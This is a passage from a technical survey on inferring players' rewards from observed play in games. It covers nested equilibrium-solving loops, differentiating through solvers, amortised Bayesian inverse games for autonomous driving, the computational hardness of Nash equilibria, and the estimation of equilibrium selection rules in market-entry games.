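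A habit like that distorts the inferred payoffs however long the record is. Suppose the row player in the running example habitually favours the first action, as if it paid 0.2 more, and the column player adapts. With $\eta=1$, the frequencies become 0.509 and 0.367. An observer who applies the two log-odds equations would infer $a=1.67$ and $t=0.64$ instead of the true values, 2 and 1. To correct this, the observer would need to see the same player in other games. Hoelzemann and colleagues could separate habits from preferences because they had set the monetary payoffs, which an observer of an unfamiliar game cannot do.

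## Methods that solve the game again during learning

Lin and colleagues' quadratic programme and Liao and colleagues' log-odds equations both start from estimates of the players' policies, so neither requires the observer to solve a game. But in a large game, no record shows how the players behave in every state. The observer can still compute the equilibrium that a candidate reward function implies and compare it with the recorded play. This requires solving the game again for every new candidate.

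### The nested loop

The procedure has four steps:

1. Propose a reward function $r_\theta$, where $\theta$ is a list of parameters.
2. Compute an equilibrium of the game with those rewards.
3. Measure how well the equilibrium fits the observed play.
4. Adjust $\theta$ to improve the fit, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 usually takes most of the time. How often the observer has to repeat it depends on how they search for better parameters.

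| Search method | Equilibria to compute |
|---|---|
| $K$ gradient steps, nudging each of $d$ parameters to see its effect | $K(d+1)$ |
| $K$ gradient steps, with a formula for the gradient | $K$ |
| A grid with $g$ values of each parameter | $g^d$ |
| Posterior sampling with $N$ proposals | $N$ |

With ten parameters and 1,000 steps, the first method must compute 11,000 equilibria and the second 1,000. A grid search over ten values of each parameter must compute ten billion. Small steps also let the solver start from the previous equilibrium, which is often close to the new one.

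Solvers rarely find an equilibrium exactly, and their errors can send the search in the wrong direction. Suppose the players of the running example follow a quantal response equilibrium with a rationality parameter of 1, and the observer knows every payoff except the 2 in the top left corner. If the observer's current guess is 3, the column player should use the first action 31% of the time, but the recorded frequency is 39%. A lower payoff would make that action less dangerous for the column player, so the observer should reduce the guess. But if the solver stops early and returns 42%, the observer will raise it instead. The solver's error must therefore be smaller than the difference between predicted and observed play. Since that difference shrinks as the reward estimates improve, a tolerance that works at first may be too loose later.

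Errors in the equilibrium also limit how accurate the final rewards can be. In Liao and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the squared error in the reward parameters grows with the square of the error in the strategies, so doubling the error in the strategies can double the error in the rewards.

### Comparing demonstrators with equilibrium players

An early version of the loop comes from Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems*. Their method keeps a list of every equilibrium it has computed. In each round it solves the game under the current reward, adds the resulting policies to the list, and looks for a reward under which the observed players, or demonstrators, would not have gained by switching to a policy on the list. Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning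 with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, write the quantity to maximise after $k$ rounds of a zero-sum game as

$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_s\Big(h\big(V^{E,E}(s)-V^{j,E}(s)\big)+h\big(V^{E,j}(s)-V^{E,E}(s)\big)\Big),$$

minus a regulariser. Here $V$ is the first player's value, and the superscripts give the two players' policies, with $E$ for a demonstrator and $j$ for the equilibrium from round $j$. The function $h$ leaves positive numbers alone and doubles negative ones, so a reward scores badly if either demonstrator could have done better.

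Each difference changes one player's policy and keeps the other demonstrator in place. That makes sense if the demonstrators were in equilibrium, but Wang and Klabjan doubt that players of Go or of team sports ever are. They assume only that the demonstrators played reasonably well. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium player (marked $*$) does at least as well against a demonstrator as against another equilibrium player, so

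$$V^{*,E}(s)\ \ge\ V^{*,*}(s)\ \ge\ V^{E,*}(s).$$

Wang and Klabjan look for the reward that brings the two ends together:

$$\min_R\ \mathbb{E}_s\big(V^{*,E}(s)-V^{E,*}(s)\big).$$

This gap is the sum of how far each demonstrator falls short of equilibrium play against an equilibrium opponent. To estimate it, the algorithm simulates games from recorded states. The demonstrator makes only the first move in each game, and the equilibrium policies make the rest, because the record does not show what the demonstrator would do in other states.

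The gap measures how much payoff a player loses through bad actions, but it does not depend on how often the player uses each good one. When both players of the running example mix their two actions in equilibrium, either action earns the same against an equilibrium opponent, so the gap is zero whatever frequencies the demonstrators used. It is also zero whether the top left payoff is 2 or 5, although the equilibrium frequency of the first action is 40% with a payoff of 2 and 25% with a payoff of 5. If the row player also has the third action, which always yields −3, and the demonstrator uses it in 2% of rounds, each use loses 3.2. The gap is then 0.064, which gives the algorithm some information to learn from.

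### How the algorithm alternates

One neural network represents the reward, and two more represent the players' equilibrium policies. The policy networks train at every iteration. After every 1,000 iterations, the algorithm estimates how much the two players could gain in total by switching to best responses. If the total is below 3, it makes 20 adjustments to the reward. Otherwise it leaves the reward unchanged. A run of 500,000 iterations therefore changes the reward at most 10,000 times, or once every 50 iterations on average.

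To find an equilibrium policy for one player, the algorithm trains that player against an opponent that learns to exploit it. The opponent gets about nine updates for each one the player gets, so that it stays close to a best response. Wang and Klabjan prove that this training has no local maxima to get stuck in when the policy stores a separate probability for each action in each state, but the proof does not extend to neural networks.

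When the algorithm adjusts the reward, it treats the equilibrium policies as fixed. With a single player this would be harmless, because the policy is already optimal, so a small change in it has no first-order effect on its value. In a game, the equilibrium policy is usually not the best reply to a demonstrator who makes mistakes. Suppose the row demonstrator of the running example uses the first action 40% of the time and the column demonstrator uses it 60% of the time. With the policies fixed, raising the top left payoff by a small amount $\delta$ appears to widen the gap by $0.08\delta$, so the algorithm lowers the payoff. But once it solves the game again, the gap is zero, as it was before. The payoff can drift this way without improving the fit. The problem shrinks as the demonstrators get closer to equilibrium.

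### The chasing game

Wang and Klabjan tested the algorithm on a five-by-five grid where two predators chase two prey. In each round, every animal stays where it is or moves one square. The predators' reward is

$$R(s)=-\max_{j}\min_{i}d_{ij},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between predator $i$ and prey $j$. What counts is thus the prey that is farthest from its nearest predator, and the predators do badly if they both chase the same one. The game has $25^4=390{,}625$ states. Each team counts as a single player with 25 combinations of moves, so this is a two-player game, although there are four animals on the grid.

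To generate the demonstrations, Wang and Klabjan computed equilibrium policies under the true reward, then gave each animal a 5%, 10% or 20% chance of making a different move from the one its policy chose. At the 20% error rate, all four animals followed their policies in only 41% of rounds. The demonstrations contained 32,000 games of ten moves each.

A reward of zero everywhere would close the gap completely, so the algorithm also minimises a regulariser:

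$$\phi=0.25\Big(\mathrm{cov}(R,\bar D)+\big|\mathbb{E}R\big|+\big|\mathrm{var}(R)-5\big|\Big).$$

The first term favours rewards that fall as the average of the four distances between predators and prey, $\bar D$, increases. It adapts the strong covariance prior of Lin and colleagues and encodes which team wants to be close to the other. The last two terms keep the reward's mean near zero and its variance near 5.

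Wang and Klabjan compared their method with adaptations of the two older methods. The table gives ranges across the three error rates. Losses measure how much worse the learned policy does than equilibrium play against an equilibrium opponent.

| Method | Correlation with true reward (absolute value) | Predators' loss | Prey's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Klabjan | 0.65–0.68 | 10.3–13.3% | 4.4–9.3% |
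| Lin and colleagues, adapted | 0.02–0.28 | 24.1–68.5% | 33.0–33.5% |
| Reddy and colleagues, adapted | 0.11–0.31 | 100.0–200.1% | 38.9–41.9% |

The correlations are less impressive than they look. If the four animals stand on random squares, the average distance correlates with the true reward at roughly 0.7 in absolute value. A reward based on the regulariser alone, without the demonstrations, would therefore score about as well.

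The way the policies changed during training is better evidence that the algorithm learned from the demonstrations. After 20,000 iterations, when the reward still mostly reflected the regulariser, the prey settled in opposite corners and the predators stayed on the diagonal between them. By the end, the predators coordinated their pursuit and the prey kept moving away. The final policies also did much better against equilibrium opponents than the early ones.

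The older methods used the same regulariser, but the comparison does not show their best performance. The quadratic programme of Lin and colleagues would have needed about 20 million constraints, so Wang and Klabjan sampled the constraints and replaced them with penalties. They limited the method of Reddy and colleagues to ten rounds because computing equilibria takes so long. Even then, it took more than three times as long as the others. Wang and Klabjan suspect that its results depend heavily on the number of equilibria on its list.

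The quality of the demonstrations made little difference to the learned policies. More errors mainly reduced the range of the recovered rewards, which hardly affects what the players prefer. But the errors were random, and their likelihood did not depend on how much they hurt the player. People also make systematic mistakes, such as chasing the nearest prey when another matters more, which an algorithm could easily interpret as preferences. The demonstrators' policies also came from the same solver the algorithm uses in its inner loop, so any weakness in the solver would affect both sides of the comparison.

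The size of game the loop can handle depends on the solver. Wang and Klabjan also compared their solver with an older one on games whose rewards were known. On the small grid, predators trained by the two solvers did about equally well against the same prey, scoring −20.3 with the new solver and −21.2 with the older one. On a ten-by-ten grid, which has 100 million states, they scored −44.7 with the new solver and −87.4 with the older one, while predators that moved at random scored −94.2. With the older solver in the inner loop, the algorithm would have compared the demonstrators on the larger grid with players who were barely better than random.

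### Differentiating through the solver

Holding the policies fixed is unnecessary if one can calculate how the equilibrium responds to a change in the rewards. *What Game Are We Playing?* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2018) does this for two-player zero-sum games. It uses quantal response equilibrium, with the rationality parameter fixed at 1, because this equilibrium changes smoothly with the payoffs. A Nash equilibrium can jump when a payoff changes slightly, which leaves no gradient to follow.

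Let $x$ hold both players' strategies, and let $F(x,\theta)=0$ stand for the equilibrium equations. If $\theta$ changes a little, $x$ has to change in such a way that the equations still hold:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\,\frac{dx}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}=0.$$

This is a linear system for $dx/d\theta$. The technique, called implicit differentiation, requires only the equilibrium, not the steps the solver took to reach it.

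In the running example, let $\theta$ be the payoff in the top left corner, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of the two players' first actions. Differentiating the log-odds equations at the true payoff of 2 gives

$$\frac{p'}{p(1-p)}=q+5q',\qquad \frac{q'}{q(1-q)}=-p-5p'.$$

With $p\approx0.489$ and $q\approx0.391$, the solution is $p'\approx-0.019$ and $q'\approx-0.094$. Raising the payoff by 0.1 therefore lowers the row player's probability of using the first action by about 0.2 percentage points and the column player's by about 0.9. Holding the column player fixed would give the wrong sign for the row player, a rise of about one point.

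Ling and colleagues compute the equilibrium by Newton's method, which solves a linear system at each step. The gradient uses the same matrix. For a payoff table $A$ and a measure of fit $L$, such as the log-likelihood, the gradient is

$$\nabla_A L=y_p\,q^{\top}+p\,y_q^{\top},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are now the full strategies, and $y_p$ and $y_q$ come from one more linear system with $\nabla_pL$ and $\nabla_qL$ on the right-hand side. A single calculation thus gives the effect of every payoff at once, so the cost of each step in the outer loop hardly depends on the number of parameters. The payoffs can themselves be the output of a neural network that takes in outside information, such as the weather in a game between poachers and rangers. The gradient then passes through the solver into the network.

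The method also works for games in which players take turns and hide information from each other, such as poker. These games become huge when written as a single table. One-card poker with 13 cards gives each player $2^{26}$ complete plans, or about 67 million. Ling and colleagues instead assign probabilities to sequences of actions, of which there are only 52. They prove that a suitable entropy bonus then gives the same behaviour as quantal response equilibrium in the full table.

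They ran three experiments, all with simulated players who followed the assumed equilibrium:

- In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the sizes of the three possible wins depended on two observable features. The estimates improved greatly with more data, but a sample of 200 could lead the method far from the true payoffs.
- In poker with four cards, the dealer used a stacked deck, and the task was to infer the chance of each card from the betting. Counting cards would be easier, but the method can also recover what the players believe about the deck, which may be wrong.
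- In a security game, a defender divided five analysts between two targets. Each analyst had a 50% chance of stopping an attack. The method recovered the values of both targets from the defender's choices alone.

In rock-paper-scissors, increasing the number of observations from 2,000 to 5,000 made the predicted strategies more accurate but not the estimated payoffs. Liao and colleagues' tests showed a similar pattern, which a better solver can't fix.

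A follow-up, *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019), introduced solvers that were several orders of magnitude faster and a more general model of quantal response. It left general-sum games to future work.

### Posterior distributions and the cost of sampling

Gradient methods end with a single estimate, which can be misleading when several rewards fit about equally well. For example, an oncoming car that is still some way from an intersection moves in much the same way whether the driver will turn left or go straight. Liu, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games*, plotted the likelihood of the car's movements for every possible destination and found a large, nearly flat region. A maximum likelihood method still has to return one point in that region, and in their example it returned a destination straight ahead. The robot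 car drove on as if that estimate were certain, and by the time the other driver's left turn became obvious, it could no longer avoid a collision.

A posterior distribution would have kept both possibilities open. The standard way to sample from one is to propose a new parameter $\theta'$ near the current $\theta$ and accept it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(y\mid\theta')\,f(\theta')}{p(y\mid\theta)\,f(\theta)}\right),$$

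where $y$ is the observed play and $f$ is the prior. The likelihood $p(y\mid\theta')$ depends on the equilibrium under $\theta'$, so each proposal requires the observer to solve a game, even if they then reject it. At a hundredth of a second per game, 10,000 proposals take 100 seconds, much longer than a driver has at an intersection.

Other ways of computing the posterior also require solving the game repeatedly. *Bayesian Learning of Parametric Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (2026), which studies models of very large populations, calls computing a Nash equilibrium at every point of a grid the naive approach. A particle filter keeps a set of candidate parameters and reweights them with each new observation, but each update requires many equilibria. A variant of the Kalman filter needs fewer, but its belief has a single peak, so it can't represent that a driver will either turn left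 or go straight.

### Solving the games in advance

Liu and colleagues move all this work to a training phase. They use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder turns 15 time steps of observed driving into a Gaussian distribution over a list of 16 numbers, $z$. The decoder turns a sample of $z$ into the unknown game parameters, here the other driver's destination. A game solver then uses the destination to compute the equilibrium paths of both cars, and training compares those paths with the observed ones. The decoder in an ordinary autoencoder would output the reconstructed observation directly, but using the solver forces this decoder's output to be interpretable as a destination.

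With $e(z\mid y)$ for the encoder's distribution and a standard Gaussian $p(z)$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim e(z\mid y)}\log p(y\mid z)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(e(z\mid y)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

averaged over the observations. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the encoder's distribution close to $p(z)$ unless the observation gives it a reason to differ. The gradient passes through the solver by implicit differentiation, as in the method of Ling and colleagues.

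Training doesn't require labels for the drivers' destinations. Passing draws from $p(z)$ through the decoder gives a prior over destinations that is learned from the data. Using draws from $e(z\mid y)$ instead gives the approximate posterior for a particular car. Both start from Gaussians, but the decoder can turn them into distributions with several peaks.

Once the networks are trained, sampling no longer involves the solver. Drawing 1,000 destinations takes about 7 milliseconds. Training took 14 hours, with 100 passes over 34,600 observations. If the solver runs one game per observation in each pass, that is about 3.5 million games. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the computation done in training is spread over every later use.

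Liu and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated encounters at an intersection. The table covers those in which the other driver turned left and shows how often the cars came closer together than they ever did when the robot knew the true destination. Liu and colleagues call these cases collisions, though the cars did not necessarily touch.

| How the robot estimated the destination | Other driver reaches the intersection first | Robot reaches it first |
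|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| MAP estimate from the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random starting point | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, starting point from the learned prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Random draw from the learned prior, ignoring behaviour | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Maximum likelihood was hardly safer than ignoring the other car's behaviour. The MAP estimate, which is also a single point, was nearly as safe as the full posterior, so most of the improvement came from combining the prior with the observations. The full posterior helped most when the cars arrived at almost the same time. Robots that relied on the MAP estimate sometimes committed too early, so both cars accelerated and then had to brake. When the other driver went straight, however, the MAP estimate was the most efficient, because robots with the full posterior were occasionally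 too cautious.

A second experiment tested whether the posterior stays wide when the behaviour is uninformative. One car followed another in a single lane, and the observer inferred the rear driver's desired speed. When the front car was faster, the rear driver could travel at that speed, and the posterior was narrow and correct. When the front car was in the way, the observer could learn only that the rear driver wanted to go at least as fast as they were going, and the posterior had two peaks and stayed close to the prior.

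In these tests, the other drivers followed equilibria of the same games the solver used in training, and their destinations came from the same distribution. A real driver might have a destination that never occurred in the training data, or care about something the cost function leaves out. The games are also general-sum, since both drivers want to avoid a crash, and the solver returns only one local equilibrium when there may be several. If a real driver followed a different one, for example by going first when the solver's equilibrium has them yield, the network could infer the wrong destination.

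*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to camera images, which can help before a car's movements reveal its driver's intentions. In one simulation, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight. When the other driver turned left and arrived first, the collision rate was 1.57% for a network given only movements and zero for one also given an image. In another simulation, trucks could not turn left, while cars did so half the time. Images could not show whether a car would turn, but they allowed the robot to stop steering away from trucks. The colour code makes the first task much easier than inferring a real driver's intentions, though Jain and colleagues compare the colours to a turn signal.

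Some games have enough structure that neither the solver nor the long training is needed. *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (2026) covers continuous-time games in which the observer can measure the state, its rate of change and both players' control inputs. The conditions for optimal play are then approximately linear in the unknown parameters. If the errors are Gaussian, the posterior is too, and a simple formula updates it after each measurement. But a Gaussian has only one peak, so this method would also work poorly for a driver who might either turn left or go straight.

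## Why games beyond two-player zero-sum are harder

In the football and chasing games, two sides had exactly opposite aims. In most markets and on most roads, competitors also share some aims. Firms that compete for customers all lose from a price war, and drivers who compete for space all want to avoid a crash. Once rewards no longer add to zero, the observer has trouble computing an equilibrium and deciding which of several equilibria the players follow, even with only two players. With three or more players, the number of unknown payoffs and the amount of data needed also become unmanageable.

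| | Two players, zero-sum | Two players, general-sum | Three or more players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing an equilibrium | Linear programme | PPAD-complete | At least as hard, even if zero-sum |
| Several equilibria | All have the same value | Values can differ | Their number can grow exponentially |
| Unknown payoffs, three actions each | 9 | 18 | 81 with three players, 1,215 with five |
| Joint actions, three actions each | 9 | 9 | 27 with three players, 243 with five |

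### Computing an equilibrium

Let $A$ hold the row player's payoffs and $B$ the column player's, and let $p$ and $q$ be their strategies. Write $u$ for the largest entry of $Aq$ and $v$ for the largest entry of $B^{\top}p$. These are the most each player could earn against the other's strategy, so the players' total regret is

$$u+v-p^{\top}(A+B)q.$$

In an equilibrium it is zero. If the game is zero-sum, $A+B=0$ and the last term disappears. Minimising $u+v$ is then a linear programme, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. In the running example the minimum is $0.2-0.2=0$. In a general-sum game the last term multiplies one player's unknown probabilities by the other's, so linear programming no longer works.

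Computer scientists place the general problem in a class called PPAD. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes PPAD as a class of search problems that always have a solution because of a specific combinatorial principle. In a network of one-way links where each point has at most one link in and one link out, a point with a link out but none in starts a line, and that line must end somewhere. The task is to find an end, but the network can be so large that following the line takes exponentially many steps. A PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all the others. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that the more familiar label, NP-complete, applies to yes-or-no questions. It does not fit here because the answer to "does this game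 have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes.

*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2005) proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Two more papers soon extended this result to three players. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) then proved it for two-player general-sum games, whose simpler structure had left some hope of an efficient algorithm.

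Settling for an approximate equilibrium helps only a little. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can find strategies with regret below $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in both the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and $n$ actions, the fastest method known to Chen and colleagues takes time $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$, so halving the tolerated regret quadruples the exponent. This is a problem for the nested loop, whose solver must become more accurate as the reward estimates improve.

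These are worst-case results, and many games are easier. Two-player games with randomly drawn payoffs can be solved in polynomial time. The solver for the two cars at an intersection was fast enough to run millions of times in training, though it found only local equilibria. Explaining an observed equilibrium is also much easier than computing one, as the next section shows.

Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that finding a Nash equilibrium is still in PPAD when a game has many states and players use stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. They also show that the problem remains PPAD-hard if only one player acts in each state.

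A linear programme can find a correlated equilibrium in a game played once, but the problem is harder in games with many states. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that, with two players, it is PPAD-hard to find even a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker notion in which players decide whether to obey a mediator before they hear their instructions. The proof uses games in which players take turns, so the mediator has nothing to coordinate and the equilibrium has to be a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves the same hardness without turn-taking, in games where both players affect the rewards but only one controls how the state changes.

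The difficulty goes away if policies can also depend on time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that players can learn time-dependent coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time if they share a source of randomness. But an observer would find these policies harder to estimate, because players may follow different rules in the same state at different times, so the observer can't simply pool data from every visit to that state.

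### A third player who absorbs the balance

With three players, knowing that a game is zero-sum no longer helps. Von Neumann and Morgenstern observed that any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a player who receives whatever makes the total zero. In the game of chicken from earlier, the drivers get 6 each if both give way, 7 and 2 if only one dares, and nothing if they crash. Adding a bystander who makes no choices and pays 12, 9 and nothing in these cases, respectively, makes the game zero-sum. The drivers' incentives don't change, so the equilibria don't either. A fast algorithm for three-player zero-sum games would therefore solve every two-player general-sum game. An observer who knows that the payoffs add to zero can work out the bystander's payoffs from the drivers', but still has to find the drivers'.

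Minimax strategies also stop being equilibria. A driver can guarantee a payoff of 2 by always giving way, and no other strategy guarantees as much. The minimax likelihood would therefore predict that both drivers give way, even though either could gain by daring instead.

With a third player, a solver may also be unable to find an exact equilibrium. If the payoffs in a two-player game are rational numbers, at least one equilibrium has rational probabilities, and a solver can find it exactly. Nash found a three-player game with rational payoffs in which every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities, so a solver can only approximate them. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) finds a similar difficulty in stochastic games, which have many states, when players move one at a time. Finding an exact equilibrium is in PPAD with two players, but with four it is at least as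 hard as comparing sums of square roots, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

### Three equilibria, several likelihoods

Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other gives way. The driver who dares gets 7 and would get 6 by giving way. The other gets 2 and would crash by daring, which pays 0. To find the third equilibrium, suppose the other driver gives way with probability $x$. Giving way then yields $6x+2(1-x)=4x+2$ and daring yields $7x$. These are equal at $x=2/3$, so each driver gives way two thirds of the time. Each earns $14/3$, for a total of about 9.33, compared with 9 in the other two equilibria.

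A two-player zero-sum game can also have several equilibria, but they all have the same value, and if the players choose strategies from different equilibria, those strategies still form an equilibrium. This isn't true of chicken, where each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. If both act on that preference, they go straight and crash.

The payoffs alone no longer determine the probability of an outcome. The observer also needs a selection rule, which gives the probability that the players follow each equilibrium. The table shows the likelihood of a single round under five such rules, all with the true payoffs.

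| Selection rule | Row dares, column gives way | Both give way | Both dare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row's favourite equilibrium | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Column's favourite equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of these two, with equal chances | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Any of the three, with equal chances | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| The equilibrium with the highest total | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

Suppose both drivers give way, and the observer compares the true payoffs with an alternative in which a driver who dares alone gets only 5. Under the alternative, giving way is always better, so this outcome has a likelihood of 1. Under the true payoffs, its likelihood is 0.44 if the drivers follow the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and 0.15 if all three equilibria are equally likely. If the observer assumes that drivers never randomise, the likelihood under the true payoffs is zero, and the observer would reject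 them after one round.

The likelihood of the observed play also depends on how often the players choose an equilibrium. Suppose all three equilibria are equally likely, and only the row driver dares in one round and only the column driver in the next. If the drivers choose an equilibrium afresh each round, the likelihood of these two outcomes is 0.17. If they choose once and keep to it, the likelihood is 0.016, because only the randomised equilibrium can produce both outcomes.

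Quantal response equilibrium is unique in zero-sum games, but in chicken it is unique only when the players are quite careless. With a rationality parameter of 1, chicken has a single quantal response equilibrium, but with a parameter of 2 it has three. In one, each driver gives way 60% of the time. In the other two, one driver gives way 96% of the time and the other 15%.

### Estimating a selection rule

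Economists ran into the same problem when they studied why firms enter markets. Entry is often a game of chicken, since a town may have enough customers for one firm but not two. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, describe three responses. Some researchers predict only what the equilibria have in common. In chicken, exactly one player dares in both equilibria where neither player randomises, so researchers can model how many firms enter and ignore which ones. Others derive bounds on the payoffs. Bajari and colleagues estimate the rule that selects an equilibrium along with the payoffs.

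If $E(u)$ is the set of equilibria under payoffs $u$, and $e_i(a_i)$ is the probability of player $i$'s action in equilibrium $e$, the likelihood of a joint action $a$ is

$$P(a)=\mathbb{E}_u\Big(\sum_{e\in E(u)}\lambda(e)\prod_i e_i(a_i)\Big),\qquad \lambda(e)=\frac{\exp(\beta\cdot y(e))}{\sum_{e'\in E(u)}\exp(\beta\cdot y(e'))}.$$

The expectation is needed because the payoffs include a random part that the players know and the observer doesn't. The vector $y(e)$ lists features of an equilibrium, such as whether it avoids randomising or has the highest total payoff, and $\beta$ contains their weights. In chicken, a weight of 1 on having the highest total payoff and 0 on everything else gives the randomised equilibrium a probability of $e^1/(e^1+2)$, or 0.58. The probability that both drivers give way is then 26%.

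If the payoffs are known, estimating the selection rule can be easy. Crashes in chicken happen only in the randomised equilibrium, in one round out of nine, so a crash rate of 5% means that the drivers use that equilibrium 45% of the time. The problem is much harder when the payoffs are unknown. Even after Bajari and colleagues set the payoff of one action per player to zero, a game with two players and two actions each has four unknown payoffs, but the frequencies of the four outcomes give only three independent numbers. An observer therefore can't determine the payoffs, even if the selection rule is known.

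To get more information, the observer needs a variable that changes one player's payoffs but not the others'. A construction firm's distance from a building site, for example, affects its own costs but not its rivals'. If this variable takes $K$ values for each of $N$ players, the number of situations to observe grows like $K^N$ and the number of unknowns only like $K^{N-1}$, so with enough variation there can be more evidence than unknowns. Extreme values are especially useful because, when a rival is so far away that it will certainly stay out, the remaining firm faces a single-player decision, which reveals its payoff from entering alone.

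Computing the likelihood also requires finding every equilibrium. For five players with two actions each, this took Bajari and colleagues up to 20 minutes per payoff table. At that rate, 1,000 candidate tables could take two weeks. They instead draw a fixed collection of payoff tables, solve each one once, and give more weight to the tables that the current parameters make likely. When the parameters change, only the weights need to be recomputed. In their simulations, the whole estimation took less than a day of computing time.

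Bajari and colleagues applied the method to 414 contracts for paving highways in California, where firms decide whether to spend money preparing a bid. A game with all 271 bidders was far too large to solve, so they modelled the four largest firms and took the others' decisions as given. They estimate that an equilibrium with the highest joint profit is about 600 times as likely to be played as an otherwise identical one, which they interpret as a sign of tacit collusion. The firms also seemed to favour equilibria with randomisation, but the 95% interval for the weight on randomisation includes zero.

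### Accepting bounds

*Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) warns that an equilibrium selection rule chosen for convenience may be wrong and distort the estimated payoffs. The alternative is to leave the rule unspecified. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, distinguishes incoherent models from incomplete ones. A model with several equilibria is incomplete, meaning that it restricts what can happen but does not give every outcome a single probability.

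For example, suppose a candidate set of payoffs implies that in 20% of towns only the first firm can make a profit, and in another 30% either firm can profit alone but not if both enter. If firms don't randomise, the first firm should be the only entrant in 20% to 50% of towns. An observed frequency of 55% would rule out the candidate under any selection rule. The candidates that pass such tests form a set, much like the feasible reward set. Under suitable conditions the data still determine the payoffs, and Tamer shows that accounting for the multiplicity can give a more precise estimate than existing methods that ignore it.

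Randomised equilibria fit into this approach too. *An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference* (2026) lets an unrestricted selector choose among all three equilibria of an entry game, and allows the researcher to add assumptions about the selector, such as that it treats the two firms alike. In chicken, the payoffs imply a sharp prediction even when the selector is unrestricted. Both drivers give way in 4/9 of rounds in the randomised equilibrium and crash in 1/9, and neither outcome occurs in the other two equilibria. Over a long record, both drivers should therefore give way four times as often as they crash, however often they use each equilibrium. If the two outcomes were equally common, the observer could reject the payoffs.

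We can bound how much a player values an outcome without assuming that the players are in equilibrium. *Indirect inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* (2026) describes an auction model that assumes only that bidders never bid more than the item is worth to them and never let a rival win at a price they would have been willing to beat. If a bidder stops at 80 and a rival wins at 100, the item is worth between 80 and roughly 100 to the bidder who stopped.

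However, an observer can't predict what the players will do next from bounds alone. To predict play after a change in the rules, the observer has to know which equilibrium the players will follow. Bajari and colleagues give this as a main reason for estimating the equilibrium selection rule.

### Payoff tables and joint actions

If each of $N$ players has $M$ actions, a player's payoff table has $M^N$ entries, one for every joint action. But a player's indifference between actions still gives only $M-1$ equations.

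| Players, with three actions each | Entries in one player's table | Equations for that player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 2 |
| 5 | 243 | 2 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 2 |

In a stochastic game, each player has a separate reward table for every state. If the game is zero-sum, the observer can calculate one player's table from the others. With five players who have three actions each, that still leaves four tables of 243 entries to infer for each state.

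In practice, observers have to assume that the payoff tables have a simple structure. In the entry models that Bajari and colleagues describe, a firm's average profit depends on the town's characteristics and on how many rivals enter, but not on which ones. For a firm with four potential rivals, two numbers (the profit from entering alone and the loss per rival) then replace the 16 possible payoffs from entering. Mean-field models, used for very large populations, simplify further by including only how common each action is. These assumptions serve the same purpose as the strong covariance prior in the football game, and they can be wrong in the same way, for example when one rival reduces a firm's profit more than the others do.

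The data become sparse just as quickly. Suppose each player uses a favourite action 90% of the time and two others 5% of the time each. A given combination of rare actions then occurs once in 400 rounds with two players, but once in 3.2 million with five. The payoffs for such a rare combination hardly affect the players' choices, so the observed play provides almost no information about them. Those payoffs could matter a great deal if a rule change made the combination common.

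Assuming a Nash equilibrium makes strategies easier to estimate, because the players then act independently. An observer can estimate each player's strategy separately and multiply the probabilities, which takes 10 numbers for five players with three actions each. In a correlated equilibrium, the observer has to estimate the joint distribution, which takes 242 numbers. A correlated equilibrium is easier to compute in a game played once, but estimating one takes far more data.

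### Five solution concepts

Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extend the quadratic programme for zero-sum games to two players with general-sum rewards. To deal with multiplicity, they assume that the players agree on a solution concept that picks out one kind of play. They study five:

- In a utilitarian cooperative strategy, the players maximise their total payoff, even if one of them could gain by deviating.
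- A utilitarian correlated equilibrium has the highest total payoff of all correlated equilibria.
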